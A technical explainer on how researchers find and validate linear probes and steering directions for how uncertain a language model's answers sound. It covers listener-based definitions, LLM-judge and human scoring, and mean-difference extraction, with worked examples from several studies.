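# Validating linear probes and steering vectors for expressed uncertainty in language models

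## Expressed uncertainty and linear directions: the background

A language model can give the same answer in words that sound sure or doubtful. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "What is the 29th largest city in England?" A model might reply "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". Both replies name the same city, so they are either both right or both wrong, but the second gives a reader less reason to rely on it.

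Researchers have found directions in the internal states of several models that track this difference, and pushing the internal state along such a direction can make answers sound more or less doubtful. Validating a direction means checking that it captures the doubt in the wording rather than the difficulty of the question or something else that usually comes with doubt. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (which anyone can download and inspect) with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, answering short factual questions.

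The wording of uncertainty matters because it can change which statements people accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedges, softening phrases such as "maybe" or "I think", were added to all the wrong statements and no others. People's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. When hedges were instead placed according to the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 were on correct statements, and acceptance of those statements fell from 87% to 49%.

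Without instructions to hedge, models seldom do so when they should. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main referent missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. Nearly all of these fell into a middle category of plain statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely", and only 2.1% of wrong answers were emphatic. Plain wrong answers are still a concern because people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, according to Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*.

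### Four quantities that come apart

*Expressed uncertainty* is how much doubt an answer's wording conveys to a reader. Ji and colleagues call it verbal uncertainty. *Stated confidence* is the number or category a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. *Semantic uncertainty* is how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. *Correctness* is whether the answer is true or, in practice, whether it matches a reference answer.

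The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) call stated confidence "verbal confidence", which is a separate concept from Ji and colleagues' "verbal uncertainty", not its opposite. They used another language model to check that none of the answers in their data contained a hedge, so their findings about stated confidence come from answers that expressed no doubt.

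A model's stated confidence also may not match its internal probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probability each model assigned to the answer it chose. Across eight classification tasks, the case-by-case correlation between the two averaged 0.135.

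The usual measure of semantic uncertainty is semantic entropy. Ji and colleagues sample ten answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of probability that falls on group c. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If no two agree, H is ln 10, about 2.30. The measure describes the whole spread of possible answers, whereas confidence attaches to one of them. For the capital of France, in an example from *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), uncertainty depends on how the probability spreads over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and so on, and confidence is the probability of Paris.

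Four cases that Ji and colleagues print show how freely these quantities combine.

| Question | Reply | Doubt in the wording | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding? | Not aware of any information | High | 0.00 | No answer given |
| What is a third divided by a half? | 6 | None | 0.00 | No (two-thirds) |
| Which horse won the 2013 Grand National? | Auroras Encore | None | 1.83 | Yes |
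| What famous piece does the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contain? | Names the composer, unable to verify the piece | High | 2.30 | No answer given |

The pudding question has an entropy of zero because the model declined all ten times in much the same terms. The racing question has high entropy because the sampled answers agreed on the horse but disagreed about the jockey and the winning time. On the arithmetic question, the model made a consistent error. It divided 3 by a half in most of the ten samples, and all ten counted as the same answer.

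Steady errors can be common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the cases where all samples agreed were wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (here a wrong answer) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hedging did no better in the data of Sadi and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.56. The correlation between expressed and semantic uncertainty also varies between datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of two Llama models that Ji and colleagues tested, it was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on a third. A direction that tracks one of the four quantities may therefore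 track another well on some questions and hardly at all on others.

### A definition that rests on the listener

Ji and colleagues define expressed uncertainty through the person who hears the answer:

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

P is a proposition, here that Bournemouth is the 29th largest city in England. U is the utterance, and C is the context, here the question. Pr(P | U, C) is the probability a listener would assign to P after hearing U in that context, and expressed uncertainty is 1 minus this probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks P is 90% likely after "Bournemouth" and 60% likely after "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". The two replies then have expressed uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4.

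The formula refers to a listener's belief, not to what the model computes or whether P is true, so it covers more than hedge words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured almost exactly this probability by showing people a model's answer with an explanation and asking how likely the answer was to be right. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered people's estimates. Longer explanations raised them, though they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Under this definition, padding an answer therefore lowers its expressed uncertainty even if every hedge stays in place.

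The value also depends on who is listening. Rathi and colleagues had bilingual people decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up, and the same people discounted hedges more in Japanese than in English. A listener who already knows the ranking of English cities would hardly change their belief. In practice nobody polls listeners about each of thousands of answers, and Ji and colleagues had another language model score the wording instead. Every test of a direction depends on how well such a score reflects a listener's belief, though that question is separate from any about directions.

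### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The list at a given layer and token is an *activation*, a vector h. Ji and colleagues take activations at the last token of the question, before the model has produced any of its answer, so they are looking for a sign of how the answer will sound.

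A *direction* r is a vector of length 1 in the same space. The dot product r·h, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, gives the projection of h on r: how far the activation lies along that direction. A *linear probe* is a linear function of this kind, w·h plus a constant, with weights w that someone has trained to predict a label or a score. *Steering* changes the activation while the model is generating:

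h ← h + αr

Here α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. The same α does not have the same effect in every model. Qwen2.5-7B has longer activation vectors than the other models Ji and colleagues used, and it responded much less to a push of a given size. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore scales the push to the length of the activation, adding a‖h‖w.

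*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a modest value can be meaningful. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe for accuracy and another for stated confidence, and the cosine between their weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer. When they instead computed the directions from differences between group averages, the cosine reached +0.26 with a prompt that asked only for confidence and −0.63 with one that also asked for an answer. Changing the prompt or method can therefore change the vectors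 and the cosine between them.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, so that each question could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Questions that draw hedged answers lie mostly to the east, and those that draw plain answers lie mostly to the west. The direction is an arrow pointing east. Reading it means measuring how far east a point lies, and steering means moving the point east before the remaining layers process it. Ji and colleagues plotted real activations this way, using the two axes along which the activations vary most, and the two groups separate from the middle layers onward.

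With a second property, the best arrow for reading hedging can differ from the best one for pushing it. Suppose hedging points east, along (1, 0), and difficulty points north-east, along (1, 1). A question with an amount u of hedging and v of difficulty then sits at u(1, 0) + v(1, 1) = (u + v, v), so its eastward position mixes the two. Taking the dot product with (1, −1), an arrow pointing south-east, gives exactly u. But pushing along that arrow adds two units of hedging and removes one of difficulty, since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), whereas pushing due east adds only hedging. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws the same geometry for the features "cat" and "happy". The best vectors for reading and pushing can also differ in real models. Sadeghi and Becker found that they did for truthfulness and for sentiment in all three models they tested.

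The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, so it is little help in predicting whether a new feature is a direction. Expressed uncertainty therefore needs its own evidence, which Lee and colleagues argue holds only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

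### What it means for a direction to capture a behaviour

"This direction captures expressed uncertainty" can mean any of three things:

- One can read the behaviour from it: the projection r·h predicts how doubtful the answer will sound.
- Pushing along it changes the behaviour: adding αr makes answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it makes them sound less so.
- The model itself relies on it: when the model hedges of its own accord, it does so by way of this direction.

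Predictions on held-out questions test whether a probe can read a direction, but not whether the model uses what the probe finds. A probe that detected only the obscurity of a question's subject could predict hedging quite well, yet steering along its direction might not change the wording. A theorem by Kiho Park and colleagues connects reading a direction with steering along it, but as Lee and colleagues note, it covers only a model's last layer. Ji and colleagues' directions for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, come from layer 15 upward.

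Steering tests how adding a vector to a model's activations changes its output. A positive result shows that the added vector is enough to change the wording, which a probe cannot show. However, the model may use a different mechanism to produce that wording when it is not steered.

Reliance calls for a *removal test*, which deletes the component of the activation along the direction:

h ← h − (r·h)r

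After this step the projection is zero for every question, so questions no longer differ along r. If the model still hedges on the same questions, it can do so without r. Steering with a negative α, which Ji and colleagues describe as "removing" the feature, instead subtracts the same amount from every activation, so the differences between questions at that point stay the same.

Tests of whether a model relies on a particular activation often give partial results. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the whole activation just after the answer with an average one, and this only partly disrupted the model's stated confidence. They suggest that the information may be spread over several layers or that other pathways may make up for the loss. In the converse test, they removed the model's access to its answer, then restored the original activation at that single position, which recovered some of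 the original confidence.

A direction could pass all of these tests and still be the wrong one, because none of them measures what else it does. The direction must therefore also be *specific* to expressed uncertainty. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that happen to occur together in those examples. Questions that draw hedged answers are probably also harder and more obscure, and they draw more wrong answers and refusals, so the difference between the two groups of activations includes all of these factors.

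Ji and colleagues give an example of this in which they ask for the third river around Manhattan, after the Hudson and the East. The unsteered model correctly names the Harlem River. With α at 0.14, it expresses uncertainty but still names the Harlem. With α at 1.4, it replies, "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify the name of the third river." One could describe this last reply as a stronger form of the same behaviour, or as a refusal that replaces a hedged but correct answer. The listener-based definition does not settle which description is right, because the reply asserts no proposition for a listener to believe.

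Tests of specificity therefore measure what ought to stay the same, such as the correctness of the answers or the model's behaviour on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions only at strengths that disturb the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences equally, so that no direction does better just because it is applied more strongly. They add that directions with equal effects on neutral text need not disturb the task equally. A random vector of the same size is another useful comparison, since adding almost any large enough vector will change how a model writes. Even with these controls, if the scorer that measures the steered answers makes the same errors as the one that sorted the examples for extraction, a direction for some other property of the text can be mistaken for one for doubt.

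## Measuring how uncertain an answer sounds

A *scorer* is any procedure that stands in for a listener and scores how uncertain an answer sounds. Ji and colleagues used a language model as their scorer and cross-checked its scores with sentence embeddings. Other researchers count hedge words, ask the model for a numerical score, or pay people to rate the answers.

### The language model as judge

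An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores answers. Ji and colleagues use Llama-3.1-70B, which takes a question and one proposed answer and returns a decisiveness score from 0 to 1. In their prompt, they ask the judge to rate how certain the answering model is that its answer is true, based only on the answer and with special attention to hedges. Expressed uncertainty is 1 minus this score.

The prompt sets the scale with four scored examples, all answering a question about the episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* in which the character JJ becomes a profiler. An answer that starts with "I think" scores 0.8. One that starts with "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" and then says it "may be" episode 2 scores 0.6. One that places the event in "either the first or second episode" of season 6 scores 0.5. The reply "I don't know which episode you're referring to" scores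 0.0, because any answer that avoids the question gets 0.

Oddly, the answer with three hedges scores as more decisive than the one with none. The cause is a change to the original prompt, which Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) wrote for *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, with Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge. Their judge splits an answer into assertions and then scores each one, so "Either the first or second episode" becomes two assertions, and 0.5 is a sensible score for each. Ji and colleagues dropped the splitting but kept the 0.5 for the whole answer, even though a speaker could be quite sure that it was one of those two episodes.

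Ji and colleagues also changed what the judge estimates. In the original prompt, the judge estimates how likely an assertion is to be true after reading only the answer, which is close to the listener-based definition. In theirs, it estimates how certain the answering model is. The two scores usually correlate, but a judge looking for hedges may well miss the effect that longer explanations have on listeners.

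The largest change concerns evasive answers. Yona and colleagues' prompt gives them a decisiveness score of 1.0, the maximum, but this has no effect on the results because they exclude such answers. They hold that an evasive answer makes no assertion, so neither its decisiveness nor its correctness can be computed. Ji and colleagues keep evasive answers and give them a decisiveness score of 0.0, which puts refusals on the same scale as strong hedges, at the most uncertain end. In the worked examples, the most heavily hedged answer has an expressed uncertainty of 0.4, and the refusal has 1.0.

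Averaging then hides the difference between hedging and refusing. Ji and colleagues sample several answers to each question, under an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and take the mean of their scores. If all ten answers to a question are of the "not really sure" kind, the average is 0.4. Six plain answers and four refusals also average 0.4, though the model never hedged. High averages are less ambiguous, because hardly anything but refusals scores near the top of the scale. If hedged answers score at most 0.5, as in the examples, a question can average 0.9 only if at least 80% of its answers are evasive. A direction built from the highest-scoring questions may therefore substantially reflect refusal.

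### Similarity to typical phrases

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Ji and colleagues used NV-Embed-v2 to embed their answers and two lists of about 50 phrases each. An answer's score is its average cosine similarity to the phrases on one of the lists.

The first list is for *subjective uncertainty*, where the speaker lacks the knowledge. It includes "I simply don't know" and "My knowledge on this subject is limited." The second is for *universal uncertainty*, where nobody has the answer, as in "This is still an open question."

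Most of these phrases would be given instead of an answer, including refusals such as "No idea, sorry" and "I'd rather not speculate". Only a few, such as "This is just an educated guess, but...", could introduce an answer. Neither list contains "probably", "maybe" or "perhaps", so a lightly hedged answer resembles few of the phrases on them.

Another problem with the second list is that about ten of its entries complain about the question or ask for clarification, such as "Could you rephrase the question?" and "This question appears to be based on a false assumption." Ji and colleagues asked the model when McDonald's sold a million burgers, and one of the ten sampled replies was that it needed to know which McDonald's they meant. That reply would probably score high on universal uncertainty, even though it doesn't indicate whether anybody knows the answer.

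The scores also have no fixed meaning. A cosine of 0.4 does not correspond to 40% doubt, so the scorer can rank answers but cannot measure how doubtful any of them sounds. The ranking probably also depends partly on topic and length, because an embedding represents the whole text. The embedding of "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", for example, represents the town as well as the doubt. Ji and colleagues report that the embedding scores correlate highly with the judge's, but they show a comparison of the directions built from the scores, not of the scores themselves.

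### Word lists and stated numbers

Counting hedge words does not require a model. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a complete set of rules. Its list has twelve entries: "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain", and any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". Only whole words count, so the "may" in "maybe" does not add a second match. A match does not count if "not", "never" or another negation appears in the three words before it.

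Anyone can check why an answer got its score, and the count is the same every time. But the list misses many expressions of uncertainty, including "I think", "I believe", "I'm not sure" and "I don't know". It also counts "She appeared in two films" as a hedge. The list was made for explanations of moral judgments, where "appears" usually signals doubt, but in answers to trivia questions it often would not.

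The negation rule also causes errors. It would cancel the match in "not likely" and count the phrase as no hedge, but people take "not likely" to mean a probability of about 0.21, according to figures that *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools from several earlier studies. A simple count also treats every hedge as equally strong. Yona and colleagues make the same objection to yes-or-no measures of hedging, which group "I'm almost sure" with "I have no idea".

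Asking a model to state its confidence avoids having to interpret its wording. Miao and Ungar ask for a confidence score and extract the number from the reply without a judge. Other researchers ask for a category such as "medium confidence". This avoids a judge's errors, but it measures the confidence the model states rather than how uncertain its answer sounds. Under one of Miao and Ungar's prompts, the model rates its confidence without giving an answer, so there is no answer that could sound uncertain.

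The confidence a model states also depends heavily on how it was trained. Across four sets of questions, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence between 45 and 52 out of 100, while the instruction-tuned version averaged about 88. When most answers score near the top of the scale, the scores are less useful for telling them apart.

### How people read the words

Human ratings come closest to the listener-based definition, but they are expensive and noisy. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues paid online workers to rate 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. The sentences were correct answers to questions, worded from certain to very doubtful, along with some refusals. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each intended level of confidence. This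 left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had at least three ratings.

Raters had particular trouble scoring refusals. Tao and colleagues had told them to score a refusal as 0, but some gave it 100. The researchers attribute this to carelessness, and they may be right. But a rater could also interpret "I can't definitively answer that" as a confident statement about the speaker's own ignorance. The score of 0 is a rule that researchers adopted, and these ratings give little support for the idea that every listener would choose it without instruction.

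Readers also disagree about what ordinary hedges mean. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) reproduces survey results for 16 phrases and compares them with scores from an LLM judge, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, which scored 110 sentences for each phrase. Some of the results are below.

| Phrase | Readers' median | Range of the middle half of readers | Judge's average |
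|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.93 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.75 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.68 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probably not | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.33 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.20 |

The middle half of readers take "probably" to mean a probability between 60% and 75%. Other expressions are even vaguer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of the field, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Tao and colleagues think 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

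How people interpret a phrase also depends on context. In an experiment described in the same survey, people took a phrase to mean a higher probability when it referred to a common event than when it referred to a rare one. A single number for "probably" is therefore an average over readers and situations, and even a perfect scorer could not match every reader's interpretation.

### How well judges agree with people

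In the table above, the judge's average falls within the range of the middle half of readers for 13 of the 16 phrases. Yona and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024. They rewrote 100 model answers to include phrases from the same survey and found that Gemini Ultra's average score for each phrase generally agreed with the human figures. Ji and colleagues cite this result as evidence that their method is reliable.

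The original prompt did less well in later tests. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 300 answers and correlated the judge's score for each answer with the average human rating of the phrase in it. The 2024 set-up gave a correlation of only 0.21 and a rank correlation of 0.06. A revised prompt, with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the judge, raised these to 0.67 and 0.64. The same combination reached 0.68 and 0.66 on 800 longer texts that people had rated directly. The authors chose this combination because it agreed best with the human ratings, so its figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat.

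A correlation of 0.68 means the judge's scores account for a little under half of the variation in people's ratings. This is consistent with the close match in the table, because each figure there is an average over 110 sentences, and averaging removes much of the error in individual scores. A judge can therefore be good at telling whether one large group of answers sounds more doubtful than another, but unreliable on a single answer.

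Newer models are not clearly better judges. Liu and Cohan tested eight models on the 800 texts, and the correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.68 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, the oldest Gemini model they tested. GPT-5 reached 0.55. GPT-4o had the third-highest correlation, at 0.64, but by far the largest squared error, because its scores roughly tracked people's ratings but were offset from them. This offset is a serious problem when researchers count the answers above a fixed threshold, though it matters little when they only rank answers.

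Tao and colleagues tested the decisiveness prompt on their 1,622 sentences. They report mean squared errors, and the square roots give a sense of the typical miss on a scale of 100:

| Scorer | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, decisiveness prompt | 20 |
| GPT-5, decisiveness prompt | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini, direct prompt | 14 |
| GPT-5, direct prompt | 14 |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 7 |

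Changing the prompt helped more than switching to the larger model. The small trained model did best, partly because Tao and colleagues had removed the ratings that were far from average, which made the remaining ones easier to predict. Removing those ratings also hides some of the disagreement between readers.

None of these comparisons used Ji and colleagues' prompt with their judge, Llama-3.1-70B. Liu and colleagues report that large open-source models did poorly in their early tests, but not which models or how poorly. We therefore don't know how closely Ji and colleagues' scores match a listener's belief. The figures for other judges suggest that agreement is moderate for single answers and better for averages over many answers. But averaging does not reduce errors that all go in the same direction, such as those caused by a fixed rule about refusals.

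### When judges react to the wrong thing

A judge of hedging should ignore whether the answer is true. Ji and colleagues instruct the judge to go by the answer alone for this reason, but that may not be enough. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models turned probability words into numbers much as people do, except that the models' own beliefs about the statement distorted the numbers. A judge with this bias might score "The capital of France is probably Paris" as more decisive than "The capital of France is probably Toulouse", although the hedge is the same. The score would then contain some information about correctness.

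The opposite error is better documented. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges that compare an answer with a reference and classify it as correct or incorrect. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to GPT-4's answers without changing their content, then measured how often each judge accepted the answers that people had marked as correct.

| Judge | Without hedges | With hedges |
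|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Llama-3-8B also rejected more of the wrong answers, up from 46.8% to 87.2%, which shows that it had become more likely to reject any hedged answer, right or wrong. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% without hedges to 87.0% with them, though each figure comes from only 100 answers.

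Llama-3-70B looks nearly immune to hedging in the table, but it did much worse when it had to choose between the outputs of two models, with no guarantee that exactly one was correct. It preferred the stronger model's output 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to that output. Resistance to hedging in one task is therefore poor evidence of resistance in another.

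These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the effect varies too much between them to predict it for a new judge. But it is a clear risk for steering experiments, which often use an LLM judge to check that steering toward doubt leaves the content of the answers intact. If measured accuracy falls, the model may be giving worse answers, or the judge may be marking down good answers because they contain hedges. A human check of a few hundred steered answers could distinguish these explanations.

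### Three answers, scored each way

Three replies from Ji and colleagues' prompt show how much the scores can differ between methods. Higher values in the table below mean more doubt. The judge's scores come from the prompt, and the word counts follow from the twelve-entry list. The embedding ranks and human ratings are estimates.

| Scorer | "...in either the first or second episode" | "I'm not really sure about this, but I think... may be episode 2" | "I don't know which episode you're referring to" |
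|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Embedding similarity | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Hedge words | 0 | 1 ("may") | 0 |
| Stated confidence | Requires a separate question | Requires a separate question | Requires a separate question |
| Human raters | About 0.5 for each episode | Perhaps 0.75 | 1.0, if told to score refusals that way |

The estimate of 0.75 comes from Tao and colleagues' labels for their training sentences. They assign a confidence of 0.25 to the level that includes "I'm not certain, but it might have been when he was 20", which hedges about as heavily as the second reply. The judge's prompt gives the second reply a confidence of 0.6. If listeners would rate it closer to 0.25, the judge's scale places hedged answers too near the confident end and leaves a wide gap between them and refusals.

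The first reply has no hedge word and little in common with the phrases on the embedding lists, so only the judge and the human raters are likely to detect any doubt in it. But the raters' figure depends on which proposition they are rating. A listener might give each episode a probability of 0.5 and be nearly certain it was one of the two.

The word list gives the refusal the same score as a plain answer. Stated confidence comes from a separate request, so it cannot distinguish the three replies by their wording. The judge and the embedding scorer probably rank the first two replies differently for doubt, but both give the refusal the highest score. Replacing one scorer with the other can therefore reveal errors in scoring hedges, but it is a weak test of whether a high score means doubt or just the lack of an answer.

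## How a direction is extracted

Once a scorer has rated a model's answers, extracting a direction takes little more than averaging. Most potential errors come from the choice of examples.

### The mean difference, step by step

Ji and colleagues use 10,000 training questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia questions), NQ-Open (questions with answers in Wikipedia), and PopQA (questions based on entries in the Wikidata database).

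1. They ask the model each question with an instruction to answer in at most one sentence and, if it is uncertain, to show this by "precisely hedging this answer". They sample several answers per question.
2. Their LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scores every answer, and the average becomes the question's score.
3. They sort the questions by score. The highest-scoring questions form the uncertain set and the lowest-scoring ones form the certain set. They discard the rest.
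4. They record the activation at the last token of each question, at every layer.
5. At each layer they subtract the average activation of the certain set from that of the uncertain set, which gives the *mean difference* Δμ.
6. They divide Δμ by its length, so that r = Δμ / ‖Δμ‖.
7. They choose the layers at which to use the result.

The instruction in step 1 is the same for every question, so any constant effect it has on the activations cancels in the subtraction.

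The way step 3 defines the two sets affects what the direction separates. When Ji and colleagues use the direction to reduce confident errors, they put a question in one set if its average expressed uncertainty is at least 0.9, and in the other if it is at most 0.05. On the judge's scale, a question reaches 0.9 only if the model nearly always declines to answer it, and stays within 0.05 only if no more than two answers in ten start with "I think". Questions that the model consistently hedges on therefore fall in neither set, and the direction mostly separates questions the model declines to answer from questions it answers without hedging.

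They combined the three datasets for the same experiments, but their description leaves unclear whether they pooled the questions before averaging or extracted a direction from each dataset and averaged the three. Consistent refusals made up 31% of the answers they sorted on PopQA, 3.2% on NQ-Open and 1.4% on TriviaQA. If they pooled the questions, PopQA supplied most of the uncertain set, and part of the mean difference is the difference between PopQA questions and the others. Averaging separate directions would avoid this problem.

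Normalising in step 6 discards the distance between the two averages, which would have been a natural unit for steering strength. As a result, the useful range of α varies from model to model. Ji and colleagues cap α at 0.4 for Mistral-7B, 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0 for Llama-3.1-70B.

They chose layers where the two sets separate visibly in a two-dimensional plot of the activations and where the directions from the three datasets have high cosine similarity. These were in the second half of each model: layers 15 to 31 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 16 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B. They call the result a single feature, but it consists of one vector per layer, which makes 17 for Llama and Mistral and 12 for Qwen. Agreement between datasets helps to exclude layers where the direction reflects the quirks of one dataset. The direction could still represent how obscure the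 subject is, since obscure subjects probably get more hedging in all three.

### The wording enters only through the labels

The activation comes from the question alone, so ten sampled answers to the same question share one activation, however they are worded. The wording affects the direction only by determining which set the question is put in.

This has an advantage. A direction extracted from activations on the answer itself could simply detect that the word "maybe" has appeared, whereas one extracted from the question cannot. But it also means that the direction can only contain what is predictable from the question. Suppose that an activation is a sum of parts,

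h = u·a + v·b + other terms,

where u is how strongly the model will hedge, v is how obscure the subject is, and a and b are the directions that represent them. If the other terms average out, the mean difference is

Δμ = (Δu)·a + (Δv)·b,

where Δu and Δv are the gaps between the two sets in average hedging and average obscurity. The subtraction yields a pure hedging direction only if the sets are equally obscure. If a and b have length 1 and lie at right angles, and the sets differ half as much in obscurity as in hedging, the cosine between Δμ and a is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. More questions would not bring it any closer to 1, because the error comes from how the sets differ and not from noise.

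Kumaran and colleagues extracted directions for stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B from trials with high and low confidence, at several positions in the text. Steering worked at the line break just after the answer but had no effect at the last token before it. In their set-up, the model rates its confidence in a particular answer, so it makes sense that the relevant activation comes after that answer. Expressed uncertainty can come earlier. When a reply opens with "I'm not sure, but", the model must have computed whatever led to that opening by the end of the prompt. When the model adds a doubt at the end of its reply, the last token of the question may be too early to extract the direction.

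When researchers read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, two activations can differ only if the prompts differ. Researchers who want a contrast must therefore vary either the question, as Ji and colleagues do, or the text around it.

### Comparing a question with itself

To find a direction for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar vary the text around the question. They ask the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it can solve a problem, without solving it. They put each question to the model under 11 framings, ten of which add a note to the prompt. The most cautious note begins "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" and includes an instruction to stay below 20 on most problems. One of the encouraging notes ends "Trust your reasoning process." The eleventh framing has no note, and ratings under it were 95 to 100 in a pilot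 study.

The steering vector is the average of per-question differences, taken over questions that have both high-confidence and low-confidence framings. Each difference is the mean activation from framings that drew a confidence above 75 minus the mean activation from those that drew one below 25.

They write that this controls for the difficulty of the question, its topic and the framing of the prompt. Writing the activation for question q under framing k as a sum shows how far that is true:

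h(q, k) = a(q) + b(k) + c(q, k)·s

Here a(q) depends only on the question, b(k) only on the framing, c(q, k) is the stated confidence, and s is the direction they want. Both averages for a question contain the same a(q), so it cancels. What remains is

[average b over the high framings − average b over the low framings] + (gap in average confidence)·s.

The first term is zero only if the framings on the two sides have the same average effect on the activations. Each framing gives one rating per question, so no framing can be on both sides for the same question. The framings could still balance out over many questions, but that is unlikely because the notes are meant to push the ratings up or down. Going by the ranges Miao and Ungar aimed for, the low side comes mostly from the notes that urge extreme caution, and the high side comes from the encouraging notes and the prompt with no note.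 The design controls for difficulty and topic, as they say, but framing differs between the two sides.

The vector could therefore partly represent the presence of a warning in the prompt. The steering results do not show whether it does. A vector extracted only from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on trivia and general-knowledge questions, so it is not specific to mathematics. But a vector that represented only the warning would probably do the same, since a warning can lower stated confidence on any subject.

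To remove both a(q) and b(k) using the same data, one could subtract from each activation the average for its question and the average for its framing, do the same for confidence, and then relate the remaining activation to the remaining confidence. The remaining contrast comes from cases where the model was more or less confident than expected from the question and framing.

Miao and Ungar also describe the vectors in their main steering experiment differently, as the top quarter of activations, ranked by stated confidence, minus the bottom quarter. If those quarters contain different questions, the vectors again reflect differences in difficulty and topic.

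### Trained probes

The mean difference uses only the two averages. A trained probe also takes into account how widely the activations scatter around them. *Ridge regression* chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

average of (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the score to predict. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Some penalty is necessary because an activation has several thousand coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, a probe without a penalty can usually fit the training scores perfectly and still predict badly on new questions. Miao and Ungar train ridge probes and choose the penalty that works best on a separate set of questions.

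*Logistic regression* suits labels with two values. It models the probability that a question belongs to the uncertain set as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) and is fitted by choosing the weights that make the observed labels most likely. Ji and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the numerical score and logistic probes to predict a high or low label, and report that the two performed similarly. A probe for the numerical score can use every question, including the mid-range questions that the mean difference leaves out.

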